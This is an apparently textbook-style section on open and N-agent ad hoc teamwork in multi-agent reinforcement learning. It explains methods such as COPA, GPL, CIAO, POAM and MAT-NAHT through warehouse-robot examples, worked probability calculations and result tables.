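The methods above prepare an agent for many kinds of teammate, but mostly for a fixed number of them. In a warehouse, Company B might send two robots one day and four the next, and one of them might leave for its charger halfway through a lift. Researchers use the term "open team" for a team whose size or membership changes. The table shows what each kind of change means for a designer who controls every agent and for one who controls a single agent among strangers.

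| Change | Controlling every agent | Controlling one agent among strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Team size differs between episodes | The designer needs a plan for every size, but can assign the roles before work starts | The agent may meet many more line-ups, and its best job may depend on how many teammates it finds |
| Members join or leave during an episode | The remaining agents must learn of the change and take over any unfinished job | The agent must discard its beliefs about the leaver, learn about the newcomer and see how the others react |
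| A newcomer replaces a member, so the size stays the same | An identical newcomer lacks only the memory of the episode so far, but one with other skills may need another role | Beliefs about the old member now mislead the agent, and counting heads gives no warning |

Suppose one of the three robots at the box leaves, and the remaining two can't lift the box by themselves. A designer who controls both can have them sweep an aisle until a third robot arrives. But Company A's single robot can change only its own job. If it leaves to sweep while Company B's robot waits at the box, it may be away when the third robot arrives.

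### How quickly the possibilities grow

Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions at each step, and an eleventh agent raises that to almost 49 million.

An agent among strangers always has five actions, but the number of teams it might join grows with the number of strangers. If each of four strangers can be any of five types, there are 5⁴ = 625 ordered line-ups, or 70 if only the number of strangers of each type matters. If the agent may meet anywhere from one to four strangers, the totals rise to 780 and 125. A method that prepares a separate policy for each known team, as RecBayes does, would need up to 125 policies. An agent that recognises each teammate separately needs to know only the five types, but it must still work out how to act with any mixture of them.

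### Networks that accept any number of agents

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs. If a robot's network takes each teammate's position as two numbers, two teammates fill four inputs, each with its own weights. A third teammate adds two more numbers, and the network has no weights for them.

The designer can reserve places in the network's input for the largest team expected and fill the empty ones with a placeholder such as −1. Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, point out that an ordinary network has no built-in way to distinguish a placeholder from a real value, and that the network's design still limits team size. If a place stays empty throughout training, its weights are never trained on real data. If two identical teammates swap places in the input, the network may choose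 a different action although nothing in the warehouse has changed.

Parameter sharing solves part of the problem, since a new robot simply gets a copy of the shared network. But that copy still has to read a varying number of teammates, and attention with masking makes this possible. One small network turns each teammate's description into a vector vⱼ and a relevance score eⱼ, and the robot combines them into

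summary = Σ mⱼ exp(eⱼ) vⱼ / Σ mⱼ exp(eⱼ).

The mask mⱼ is 1 if place j holds a teammate and 0 if it is empty, so empty places get a weight of 0. Two teammates with equal scores each get a weight of 1/2, and if a third arrives with the same score, each gets 1/3. The summary has the same length for any team and doesn't depend on the order of the teammates. However, a weighted average doesn't always show how many teammates there are, since two with identical descriptions give the same summary as one.

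A graph network represents each agent as a node and each pair of agents as an edge. It uses one small network for all the nodes and another for all the edges, so a fourth agent adds a node and three edges but no new weights. The graph network can therefore run with a team of any size, but whether it acts sensibly with sizes it wasn't trained on has to be tested.

### A coach for a changing team

Even a fully controlled team can fail if its members learn of a change too late. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition*, give a small example. Each agent has a skill level c and either does a task (u = 1) or leaves it alone (u = 0). The team's reward is

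max(cₐuₐ) + 1 − Σ uₐ, with both the maximum and the sum taken over all agents a.

Suppose the skill levels are 5, 3 and 2. The best plan is for the most skilled agent to act alone, which earns 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. A team that never changes can find this plan by trial and error, even if no agent knows the others' skills. If the best agent leaves, the agent with skill 3 should take over for a reward of 3, but until it learns that the best agent has left, nobody acts and the team gets 1. If agents can pass messages only to their neighbours, a message may take many steps to cross the team.

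Liu and colleagues' method, COPA, adds a coach that sees everything. The players see only their surroundings. It works as follows:

1. Every T steps, the coach uses attention to read the state of the whole task, including each player's abilities, and computes a strategy for each player. A strategy is a list of numbers, z.
2. Each player chooses its own actions until the next message, using Q-values that depend on its observations, its abilities and its latest strategy.
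3. During training, a mixing network like QMIX's combines the players' Q-values into a value for the team. The error in this value trains both the coach and the players.
4. A second training objective rewards strategies that an observer could infer from what the player does next. This keeps the players' behaviour consistent with their instructions.
5. To save messages, the coach can send a new strategy only if it differs from the old one by at least a set distance β.

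Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in a strategy mean. When a player leaves, the coach computes the next strategies for the remaining players, so one of them can take over the missing player's job.

Liu and colleagues tested COPA in a game where agents carry red, green and blue resources home and catch an occasional invader. Agents differ in speed and in how well they collect each colour. The researchers trained teams of two to four agents, then tested teams of five and teams of six. In a third test, the team started with four agents and gained or lost one every 8 to 12 steps, staying between two and six. The table shows the average reward. The second column shows the share of steps on which agents received information about the whole map.

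| Method | Global information | Five agents | Six agents | Changing team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written greedy rule | – | 115 | 142 | 72 |
| QMIX with attention, no coach | 0% | 97 | 115 | 66 |
| The same, with the full view every four steps | 25% | 93 | 104 | 69 |
| The same, with the full view at every step | 100% | 157 | 180 | 114 |
| COPA, every message sent | 25% | 176 | 203 | 125 |
| COPA, β = 3 | 13% | 169 | 195 | 120 |
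| COPA, β = 8 | 4% | 109 | 131 | 81 |

Giving players the full view every four steps hardly helped, but a coach who received the same view equally often nearly doubled the score. The benefit seems to come from the coach's instructions as well as the information behind them. Sending strategies every four steps also worked better than sending them every two, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that players should follow a plan for a while.

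In a firefighting game, COPA did better than both players with a full view and players with a partial one. Those with a full view did worst, perhaps because the extra information made learning harder. COPA also did better in StarCraft, though it still lost most battles. It won 26% of one set and 12% of another, compared with 13% and 6% for a method without a coach.

Although Liu and colleagues call these teams ad hoc, COPA relies on full control. The coach and the players learn the meaning of the strategies together, so a stranger that received such a list of numbers couldn't interpret it. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) describes a harder problem, in which a manager agent assigns work to people and AI systems who may join or leave without prior coordination. The manager would have to infer each newcomer's abilities and reliability from a few interactions, which the paper calls an unsolved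 challenge.

### Continuing after a loss

A controlled team may not need a coach if its members can share the necessary information themselves. Lamenza and colleagues study drones that collect data from sensors on the ground and may fail permanently during a mission. The drones broadcast their positions and keep a shared record of which sensors they have visited. Each drone runs the same policy, which applies masked attention to the nearest unvisited sensors and the nearest working drones.

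Their method, F-MADDPG, adapts MADDPG, an earlier method with a central critic. When drone j acts, the critic's training target is

yⱼ = r + γ(1 − dⱼ)Q′,

where r is the team's reward and Q′ is the estimated value of the next step for the drones still flying. If drone j fails during the step, dⱼ is 1 and its target stops at the present reward. The survivors' targets continue with the smaller team. This gives a lost drone no credit for later rewards that its earlier work made possible. Lamenza and colleagues describe another method, MA-POCA, that does assign such credit, but they found no sign that its absence caused trouble in their task.

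Large teams can also dominate training, because a step with eight drones produces eight times as much experience as a step with one. F-MADDPG therefore chooses each starting team size with probability inversely proportional to that size, which worked better than choosing all sizes equally often. Teams trained with F-MADDPG finished missions faster on average than teams trained with a version that used ordinary fixed-input networks, and they kept working after permanently losing drones.

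Training with drone failures brought no consistent benefit, probably because when one of six drones fails with half the sensors still to visit, the other five face much the same task as five drones starting a smaller mission. The simulation also assumes reliable communication, so the remaining drones detect a loss immediately. With a poor radio link, they might not be able to distinguish a crashed drone from one that had flown out of range.

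*One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026) reports a similar result with simulated bodies carrying a table. Team membership never changed during a training episode. In one demonstration, three bodies are carrying a round table when a fourth walks in and grips a free place on the rim, while the others move to make room. In another, one of five carriers lets go and walks away, and the remaining four keep carrying the table. The policy can handle these changes because each body reads its teammates' descriptions again at every control step. Two successful episodes show that such changes are possible, but not how often they succeed. The newcomer also runs the same policy as the others, which makes it much easier to work with than a stranger.

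### A game with hidden types and changing members

A single agent among strangers can't rely on a coach or on common software. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, model its problem as an open stochastic Bayesian game. "Stochastic" means that the state changes with some randomness as the agents act, "Bayesian" that each agent has a hidden type, and "open" that the set of agents can change at every step. If θ lists the types of the agents present, the game draws the next state and the next line-up together from

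P(s′, θ′ | s, a).

The list θ′ can be longer or shorter than θ. The controlled agent, or learner, sees everyone's past actions but not their types. Rahman and colleagues assume that the learner also sees the whole state, which the warehouse robots usually can't, and that a teammate keeps its type until it leaves. The aim is to find the learner's policy with the highest expected return, given how teammates behave and how they join and leave.

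### Graph-based Policy Learning, step by step

The method that Rahman and colleagues propose, Graph-based Policy Learning or GPL, chooses an action in four steps.

1. **Describe each teammate.** A recurrent network reads the state and information about each agent, and keeps a type vector for everyone present. It learns these vectors from experience, without the list of types that Bayesian type inference needs. When a teammate leaves, the program deletes its vector. A newcomer's vector starts at zero and changes as the learner watches it.
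2. **Predict each teammate's action.** A graph network takes the type vectors and gives a probability qⱼ(aⱼ) for each action of teammate j. The prediction can depend on who else is present.
3. **Value the joint action.** Two shared networks estimate a value for each agent's action and for each pair of actions:

   Q(a) = Σ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Σ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ), summed over all agents and all pairs.

4. **Average over the predictions.** The learner i calculates a value for each of its own actions,

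   Q̄(aᵢ) = Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ E[Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)] + Σ E[Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ)],

   where j and k are teammates and the averages use the probabilities from step 2. It then takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose two robots can lift a light crate together. Lifting has a single value of −2 for the learner, because a lone attempt wastes energy, and the pair "lift, lift" has a value of 12. All other terms are 0. If the teammate has an 80% chance of lifting, the learner's lift is worth −2 + 0.8 × 12 = 7.6, so it should lift. If the chance is only 10%, lifting is worth −2 + 0.1 × 12 = −0.8, so waiting, which is worth 0, is better.

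VDN also adds up values for individual agents, but it can choose the best action for every agent. GPL can choose only the learner's action, so it has to average over its teammates' likely actions. If GPL assumed that teammates would choose whatever suited the learner best, the learner would lift in both cases.

The pair terms keep the calculation small. Ten agents with five actions each have 10 × 5 = 50 single entries. Their 45 pairs have 25 action combinations each, which adds 1,125 entries. The learner therefore works with 1,175 entries instead of 9,765,625, one for each joint action of the full team. An eleventh agent adds 5 single entries and 250 pair entries.

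Some of these terms, such as those for two teammates working together, are the same whichever action the learner takes. They don't affect its current choice, but they help in training. If two teammates catch an animal while the learner stands elsewhere, the model can credit their actions instead of the learner's. Training fits the predictor to the actions teammates actually took, and moves Q(a) towards r + γ max Q̄(aᵢ′), the reward plus the discounted value of the learner's best next action.

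Single and pair terms can't describe every task. Suppose three robots earn 1 if all of them lift a heavy box and 0 otherwise, and that any term involving waiting is 0. One robot lifting alone earns nothing, so all the single terms must be 0. Two robots lifting also earn nothing, so all the pair terms must be 0. The sum for three robots lifting is then 0, when it should be 1. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that using only single and pair terms can lower returns in tasks with certain rewards.

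### Training with three agents and testing with five

Rahman and colleagues tested GPL in three simulated tasks. Teams had at most three agents during training and up to five in the tests.

| Task | What the learner has to do | How membership changes |
|---|---|---|
| Level-based foraging | Collect objects on an 8 × 8 grid; the collectors' levels must add up to at least the object's level | Teammates stay for 15 to 25 steps and return after 10 to 20 |
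| Wolfpack | Surround moving prey on a 10 × 10 grid with at least one other hunter; standing next to prey alone loses 0.5 | Teammates stay for 25 to 35 steps and return after 15 to 25 |
| FortAttack | Defend a fort by shooting attackers | Agents drop out when shot and return after up to 80 steps |

Each time an agent entered, the program drew its type at random. Foraging and Wolfpack each had nine types, mostly hand-written, while FortAttack used policies from earlier research. The learner received rewards for its own catches and collections, so these tasks differ slightly from a Dec-POMDP, in which the whole team shares one reward.

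The table shows average returns with teams of up to five. The first four methods train one learner among the strangers. MADDPG and DGN train a whole team together, and the researchers then moved one member into a team of strangers. DGN uses a graph network. The fixed-input methods fill empty places with −1.

| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL with Q-learning | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
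| Graph network given the predicted actions as extra input | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| Graph network without predictions | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Fixed-input Q-learning | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |
| MADDPG, jointly trained | 0.91 | 19.20 | −4.83 |
| DGN, jointly trained | 0.64 | 2.18 | −5.98 |

GPL had the highest score in every task. In foraging, the fixed-input learner did about as well as the graph networks in training but fell behind when teams grew. This suggests that the graph design helps with new team sizes. Predictions helped most when GPL used them to weight its values, as in step 4. Giving them to the network as extra inputs lowered the foraging score.

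In FortAttack, the pair terms seem to have helped the learner discover how to shoot. As training progressed, GPL gave a higher value to a defender shooting an attacker within range, and this value correlated with the learner's return (0.85). All pairs share one network, so the learner can benefit from watching a teammate shoot. A learner without pair terms must first make a successful shot of its own, often against a trained attacker that shoots it first. However, the researchers chose the network and training settings for FortAttack to suit GPL, after failing to find any that worked for fixed-input Q-learning, so the comparison between the two methods probably favours GPL.

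The low scores of the jointly trained agents are harder to interpret. Both methods did better with their own partners than with strangers during training, which fits the usual problem that agents trained together learn conventions strangers don't share. But in Wolfpack with up to five agents, MADDPG averaged −1.15 with its own partners and 19.20 with strangers, so larger teams or weak partners must have caused much of the low scoring there.

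The tests also used the same types of teammate as training, so they show that GPL can handle new numbers and mixtures of familiar teammates. This is easier than handling a new type of teammate in a larger team.

### A cooperative-game account of the joint value

GPL's sum of single and pair terms was a practical choice. In *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) derive it from coalitional affinity games, which model how groups form. In these games, each agent has a weight for every other agent and values a group by summing its weights for the members. A division into groups is stable if no set of agents could form a new group that makes at least one of them better off and none worse off. When the weights are symmetric, so that any two agents value each other equally, a team that maximises the total value is stable.

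Wang and colleagues extend this game to changing teams with hidden types. The learner acts to maximise the total value that the current members place on their team over time. This total has the same single and pair terms as GPL's joint value, but the theory also suggests that pair terms must be symmetric and non-negative and that single terms must balance, which GPL doesn't require. Their algorithm, CIAO, enforces the pair restrictions directly and penalises unbalanced single terms during training.

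It comes in two versions. CIAO-C, like GPL, connects every pair of agents, and its penalty pushes the learner's single term towards each teammate's. CIAO-S connects the learner to each teammate but not the teammates to one another, like a star. Its penalty is

(λ/2)(Σ Qⱼ − Qᵢ)²,

which pushes the learner's single term towards the sum of its teammates' terms. For ten agents with five actions each, the star has 9 × 25 = 225 pair entries instead of 1,125.

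Wang and colleagues trained both versions in foraging and Wolfpack with up to three agents, then tested them with up to five and up to nine agents. CIAO-C outperformed GPL in most of these tests. The star version tended to do better in smaller teams and the complete-graph version in larger ones, possibly because the learner in a large team affects some teammates mainly through others, and the star leaves out these indirect effects.

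They also tested teams of up to five with new types of teammates. The training and test teammates shared one type in one test and none in another. CIAO did better than GPL overall, and the star graph worked better with new types than the complete graph. Wang and colleagues leave the explanation open, but an agent that learns less about how its training partners affect one another may have less to unlearn when it meets different ones.

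The results support the restrictions more clearly than the stability explanation. Forcing the pair terms to be negative made both versions much worse, as the theory predicts. But teammates in these tests stay for a set number of steps, so the learner can't get them to stay longer. The "preferences" are a way to divide the learner's reward, and the experiments don't show that real teammates have them.

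### New partners, places and team sizes together

*Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) combines changing teams with unfamiliar partners and surroundings. Its robots chase targets that move twice as fast as they do, so the robots have to cut off escape routes together.

The HOLA algorithm chooses which partners an agent trains with. It keeps a population of policies and measures the average return of teams of different sizes, not just pairs. It uses these returns to estimate how much each policy contributes to its teams, and trains new agents more often with policies that contribute little. Team size and membership also vary during training episodes.

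With a fixed team of three pursuers and unfamiliar partners, HOLA succeeded in 82% of episodes, Fictitious Co-Play in 72% and MAPPO in at most 40%. When the obstacles were also rearranged, HOLA's success rate fell to 44.0%, compared with 42.7% for another population-based method, a difference of two episodes out of the 150 run for each method.

Partners then joined and left during the chase. HOLA's simulated drones caught about 73% of targets in a familiar layout and 85% in new ones, compared with 60% and 73% for self-play. Scores were higher in the new layouts because they had three obstacles instead of one, which made it easier to corner a target. Four-legged robots caught 57% and 63%, about 6 to 10 percentage points more than with MAPPO. The policies also controlled real drones and four-legged robots without further training, though cameras around the arena tracked every robot and a central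 computer ran the policies. Li and colleagues say that larger teams and longer tasks remain difficult.

Another way to deal with newcomers is to learn a small model of each one quickly. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, predict each teammate's actions with short decision trees that can reach a prediction after any yes-or-no question. The first trees need only 1,000 examples of behaviour, compared with the 6.4 million steps that GPL took to train in foraging and Wolfpack. If a teammate repeatedly does something the trees didn't predict, the agent switches to another model or revises the one it has. This could help when a newcomer replaces a familiar teammate, which the agent can't detect from the size of the team. Dodampegama and Sridharan tested the approach in a simulated household with up to three such agents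 and a human. Each agent combines its predictions with written rules about the household, such as that it can't take something out of a closed fridge.

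## Controlling some of the agents

Most of the methods so far control either every agent or exactly one. Company A might instead supply two of the three robots at the box. Those two can train together, but neither has worked with the third, which belongs to Company B. On a busier day Company A may have only one robot to spare, so it can't train the two to depend on each other's presence.

### Drawing a team from two pools

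Wang and colleagues, who devised the example of the two companies, call the general problem N-agent ad hoc teamwork. They keep the Dec-POMDP and add a pool C of controlled agents, a pool U of uncontrolled agents and a sampling procedure X(U, C). At the start of each episode, X fills the team's M places:

1. It draws N, the number of controlled agents, which is at least 1.
2. It draws N agents from C.
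3. It draws the other M − N agents from U.

If θ stands for the parameters of the controlled policies, the algorithm looks for

max E[J(π₁, …, π_M)] over θ, with the team drawn by X(U, C(θ)).

The algorithm can't change X, just as it can't change how the world responds to actions. X may depend on the starting state. For example, strong robots may turn up more often near the loading dock. The strangers in U don't try to lower the team's return.

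The best policies depend on how often each N occurs. Suppose one pair of Company A robots succeeds in 90% of lifts when both are present and 40% when only one is, while another pair succeeds in 70% in both cases. If the two cases are equally common, the first pair averages 65%, so the second is better. If both robots are present four times in five, the first pair averages 80% and is better.

As before, N = 1 gives ad hoc teamwork and N = M gives fully cooperative learning, although Wang and colleagues' main definition covers only N < M.

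### Steering a flock with a few members

Researchers had controlled part of a team before the problem had this name. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork for Leading a Flock*, Genter, Agmon and Stone (2013) studied flocks of n agents, of which the designer controls k. At each step, each of the other m agents turns towards the average heading of the agents it can see, including itself. The controlled agents try to turn the flock in a chosen direction. They can't send messages to the others, but they can coordinate among themselves.

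Genter and colleagues proved that when m flocking agents share one position and heading, k controlled agents that they can see can turn them by at most kπ/(m + k) radians per step. In a group of ten, one controlled agent can therefore turn the other nine by up to 18 degrees per step, and two can turn the other eight by up to 36. Genter and colleagues also proved that the controlled agents in view can all take the same heading without losing any influence, because the flocking agents respond only to an average, so identical copies do as well in this task as a group with different roles.

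Genter and Stone (2014), in *Influencing a Flock via Ad Hoc Teamwork*, moved on to flocks in flight, aiming to steer birds away from places such as airports. Each controlled agent considers 50 possible headings, predicts how its neighbours would turn in response to each, and takes the heading that brings them closest to the target direction. To keep the calculation simple, it assumes that any controlled agents nearby will take the same heading as it does. The table shows the average number of steps until the whole flock faced the target direction.

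| Flock size | Share controlled | Controlled agents always face the target | Controlled agents look one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 68 | 49 |
| 200 | 10% | 34 | 26 |
| 200 | 20% | 16 | 12 |
| 100 | 10% | 66 | 58 |
| 300 | 10% | 26 | 18 |

Doubling the share of controlled agents roughly halved the time a flock took to turn. Larger flocks also turned faster, probably because all the flocks flew in the same size of area, so agents in a larger flock had more neighbours. In sparse flocks, a controlled agent can easily lose contact with the agents it should lead. *Influencing Flock Formation in Low-Density Settings* (2018) therefore proposes that controlled agents first join small flocks as ordinary members and only later start to steer.

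In slides for their 2014 talk, Genter and Stone already described ad hoc teamwork as controlling "a single agent or subset of agents". Their problem was easier than the general one in an important way, because the designer knew exactly how the uncontrolled agents would respond.

### Why copies of one good agent can fail

A simple proposal is to train one good ad hoc agent and install it in every robot Company A has available. Wang and colleagues test this idea with a small game. Each of M agents picks 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one agent picks 1. For example, the agents could be robots at a narrow aisle, where one must go in to fetch a pallet but two would block each other.

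Suppose each stranger picks 1 with probability 1/M, and write q = 1 − 1/M for the probability that it picks 0. If N independent copies each pick 1 with probability p, the team can win in two ways. Either one copy picks 1 and no stranger does, or no copy picks 1 and exactly one stranger does. The probability of winning is

W(p) = Np(1 − p)^(N−1) × q^(M−N) + (1 − p)^N × (M − N)(1/M) × q^(M−N−1).

Since 1/M divided by q is 1/(M − 1), this simplifies to

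W(p) = q^(M−N) × (1 − p)^(N−1) × [Np + (1 − p)(M − N)/(M − 1)].

For N of 2 or more, W rises from p = 0, and its slope is zero at only one point between 0 and 1, p = 1/M. The best copies therefore behave exactly like the strangers. All M agents then pick 1 with probability 1/M, and the team wins with probability M × (1/M) × q^(M−1), or

(1 − 1/M)^(M−1).

N has dropped out of the formula, so controlling more agents brings no benefit at all.

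A coordinated group can decide in advance how many of its members pick 1. If one does, the team wins when all the strangers pick 0, which has probability q^(M−N). If none does, the team needs exactly one stranger to pick 1, which has probability q^(M−N) × (M − N)/(M − 1). The second probability is never higher than the first, and two or more 1s always lose. The group should therefore have exactly one member pick 1, and it wins with probability

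(1 − 1/M)^(M−N).

| Controlled agents, out of 3 | Best independent copies | Coordinated group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1 |

A team of ten wins 39% of the time regardless of how many of its agents are copies. With a coordinated group, it wins 59% of the time when five agents are controlled and 90% when nine are.

This table shows the best possible copies, but training a single agent may not produce them. With one controlled agent among three, every value of p wins 4/9 of the time, so training does not favor 1/3. Wang and colleagues ran the game for 25 rounds with 3 points for each win. Two copies of an agent trained alone scored 22.5 on average, below the 33.3 that the best independent copies would score. Two agents trained for the general problem scored 48.9, close to the maximum of 50.

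Copying fails completely when the strangers are slightly different. Suppose each stranger picks 1 with probability 0.3. A single agent with two such strangers wins 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time by picking 1 and 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time by picking 0, so its best policy is always to pick 1. If Company A installs that policy in two robots, both pick 1 and the team always loses. If the two robots coordinate so that one picks 1 and the other picks 0, the team wins whenever the stranger picks 0, which is 70% of the time.

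Some of this loss comes from training for the wrong number of agents. If the designer trains the copies for a team with two of them, their best policy is to pick 1 about 36% of the time, which wins about 45% of games. The remaining gap, from 45% to 70%, exists because the copies have no way to take different roles.

### How copies can take different roles

Agents running identical software can behave differently. The agents that scored 48.9 shared one network, but each received its own number as an input, which would let robot 1 learn to enter the aisle and robot 2 learn to wait. If the team changes, the rule "robot 1 enters" fails when only robots 2 and 3 are working, but "the lowest number present enters" still works, provided the robots know which of them are there.

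Copies with memory can also take on different roles if they act with some randomness. Suppose two copies each pick 0 or 1 with equal probability until their picks differ, then keep those picks. Each round has a one-half chance of producing different picks, so the copies settle into separate roles after two rounds on average. Each copy has to see the other's picks and know which teammate is the other copy. Two deterministic copies that see the same things will never take on different roles.

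A designer could write any of these rules into a policy, but an agent that always trains alone among strangers gets no extra reward for learning them. To learn these rules, the group has to train together, with N varying as it will when the agents are deployed.

### A shared policy with a model of its teammates

Wang and colleagues' method for doing this is Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling, or POAM. It adds a teammate model to IPPO, and works as follows:

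1. At the start of each episode, the training program draws N uniformly from 1 to M − 1 and fills the other places from a team of strangers.
2. As in LIAM, the single-agent method described earlier, each controlled agent has an encoder that turns its own history into a vector eᵢ describing its teammates.
3. During training, two decoders use eᵢ to predict what every teammate sees and does. The networks learn to minimise ‖ô − o‖² − log p(a), where ô is the prediction of the teammates' observations o, and p(a) is the probability the decoder gave to the actions they took.
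4. The policy chooses an action from the agent's own history and eᵢ. All controlled agents share one policy network, which also receives the agent's number.
5. The critic learns from the experience of the whole team, including the strangers. The policy learns only from the controlled agents' experience.

The last step uses the strangers' experience to train the critic. Because the strangers already play well when training begins, the critic can learn what good situations are worth before the controlled agents can reach them. The policy can't learn from this experience in the same way, because PPO compares the new and old probabilities of an action under the agent's own policy, and the strangers chose their actions with other policies. This step raised returns substantially in the two tasks where Wang and colleagues tested it.

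If N is always 1 during training, POAM is the same as LIAM. Modelling becomes harder with more controlled agents because an agent must also predict teammates that are still learning. In the pursuit task below, POAM's predictions of the strangers' actions improved steadily during training, but its predictions of controlled teammates were less accurate.

### Five tasks with mixed results

Wang and colleagues tested POAM on five tasks. In one, three predators chase a prey and score when at least two of them touch it at once. The other four are StarCraft battles, three between groups of marines and one between three stalkers and five zealots. Each stranger came from a team trained together with VDN, QMIX, independent Q-learning, IPPO or MAPPO.

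There were three alternatives to POAM. The first was the best of the five ordinary methods, trained only with its own team. The second, IPPO-NAHT, trained in the same mixed teams as POAM but had no teammate model. The third trained one agent among strangers and made as many copies of it as needed. The table gives average returns for mixtures of strangers and for these copies, and shows how POAM compared with IPPO-NAHT by the end of training. A perfect return in the StarCraft tasks is about 20.

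| Task | Mixtures of strangers from different methods | Copies mixed with strangers | A whole team of copies | POAM's final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 3.7 | 9.1 | 15.7 | Higher |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 12.1 | 19.1 | 20.2 | Higher |
| 5 marines against 6 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 10.5 | Higher |
| 8 marines against 9 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 12.4 | About equal |
| 10 marines against 11 | 17.6 | 15.9 | 12.2 | About equal |

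POAM ended with a higher return in three of the five tasks. Mixtures of strangers did worst in those same three tasks, so the teammate model seems to help most when conventions clash. In the largest battle, strangers trained by different methods already scored 17.6 together, which left little to gain from recognising them. Wang and colleagues also point out that the teammate model adds no new information, because it only processes the agent's own observations. IPPO-NAHT has a memory and can learn to do the same with enough training.

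Copying worked very well for the three stalkers, which all have to alternate between retreating and shooting. It did badly in the two largest battles, where a full team of copies scored lower than copies mixed with strangers. Wang and colleagues also compared the methods at each value of N. The copies and POAM did about equally well with one controlled agent, but POAM did better at every higher N, and the copies' return fell as N rose.

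Both POAM and IPPO-NAHT did worse with strangers from new training runs. POAM kept a clear lead in the three tasks where it had led before and had a smaller lead in the other two. It also generally did better when the researchers trained both methods with strangers from three of the algorithms and tested them with strangers from the other two. However, the researchers had left out four other tasks because separately trained teams already played well together in them. The results therefore apply to tasks where conventions are known to clash, and provide little evidence of how common such tasks are.

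### One controller for the company's own agents

POAM's agents choose their actions separately, even when several of them are on the same team. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, put all the controlled agents under one transformer, in a method called MAT-NAHT. The transformer reads the recent observations and actions of every controlled agent, h, and chooses their actions one after another:

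π(a₁, …, a_N | h) = π₁(a₁ | h) × π₂(a₂ | h, a₁) × … × π_N(a_N | h, a₁, …, a_{N−1}).

In the game where exactly one agent should pick 1, the first agent can pick 1 and the others, knowing this, can pick 0. A transformer accepts inputs of any length, so the same network can control one agent or several. The network receives no direct input from the strangers, so it has to infer their behaviour from what the controlled agents see.

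MAT-NAHT needs a stronger kind of control than POAM. Company A's robots would have to pool their observations at every step so that the transformer could direct their part of the team, whereas with POAM they could work without communicating.

The only test was the battle between three stalkers and five zealots. MAT-NAHT learned in less than half as many steps as a version of POAM whose critic received the observations of all the controlled agents, and it did better with new teams of all five types. Without its record of past steps, it learned about as slowly as that version of POAM, probably because a single step rarely shows what kind of stranger is on the team. The comparison still gave MAT-NAHT an advantage, because its agents shared information while acting and POAM's shared it only during training. With three stalkers, N can only be 1 or 2, so in half of the training episodes there was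 no other controlled agent to coordinate with.

### Letting the critic see the strangers

During training, the simulator also records what the strangers see and do. McAlinden, Wang and colleagues asked in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (October 2026) whether a central critic should use this information. They compared a controlled critic, V(hᶜ), which takes only the controlled agents' histories as input, with a joint critic, V(hᶜ, hᵘ), which also takes the strangers' histories. The policy uses only the controlled agents' histories in both cases.

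If their estimates are correct, the two critics give the same advantage on average. The controlled agents can't base an action on strangers' histories they haven't seen, so averaging the joint critic's estimate over those histories gives the controlled critic's estimate. The critics differ in how much individual advantages vary around that average, and noisier advantages usually slow learning.

McAlinden and colleagues illustrate this with a game for two controlled agents and four strangers. Everyone picks 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if all six picks match. At the start of each episode, the four strangers all become "mostly 0" or all become "mostly 1", with equal probability. Mostly-0 strangers each pick 0 with probability 0.9, and mostly-1 strangers each pick 1 with probability 0.75. The controlled pair currently picks 0 together 80% of the time and 1 together the other 20%. Its average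 reward per round is then 0.525 with mostly-0 strangers, 0.067 with mostly-1 strangers and 0.296 overall.

If the pair picks 0, the controlled critic always compares the reward with 0.296, while the joint critic compares it with 0.525 or 0.067, depending on the strangers.

| Strangers | Reward | Probability | Advantage, controlled critic | Advantage, joint critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly 0 | 1 | 0.328 | 0.704 | 0.475 |
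| Mostly 0 | 0 | 0.172 | −0.296 | −0.525 |
| Mostly 1 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.704 | 0.934 |
| Mostly 1 | 0 | 0.498 | −0.296 | −0.067 |

Both columns average 0.034, but the variance is 0.221 with the controlled critic and 0.124 with the joint critic. The variance is lower with the joint critic because its prediction is closer to the actual reward than the controlled critic's in the first and last rows. In the other two rows it is further away, but those outcomes are less common.

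The joint critic can also add noise. If the pair instead picks 1 together 80% of the time, it does better with mostly-1 strangers, while picking 0 pays off mainly with mostly-0 strangers. The joint critic then predicts a low reward exactly when picking 0 works, and the variance for that action rises from 0.221 to about 0.265. (The paper gives 0.281, but the probabilities and advantages it lists give 0.265.) In general, if both critics use the same estimate of Q, the joint critic reduces the variance for an action when

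correlation(Q, V) > σ_V / (2σ_Q),

where Q is the expected return after the action, V is the joint critic's estimate, and σ measures how much each varies from one set of strangers to another.

McAlinden and colleagues conjecture that the joint critic usually helps overall, because it reduces noise most for the actions the policy takes most often. Their counterexample fits this. The pair now picks 0 only a fifth of the time, and the average variance, weighted by how often each action is picked, is 0.147 with the joint critic and 0.151 with the controlled one.

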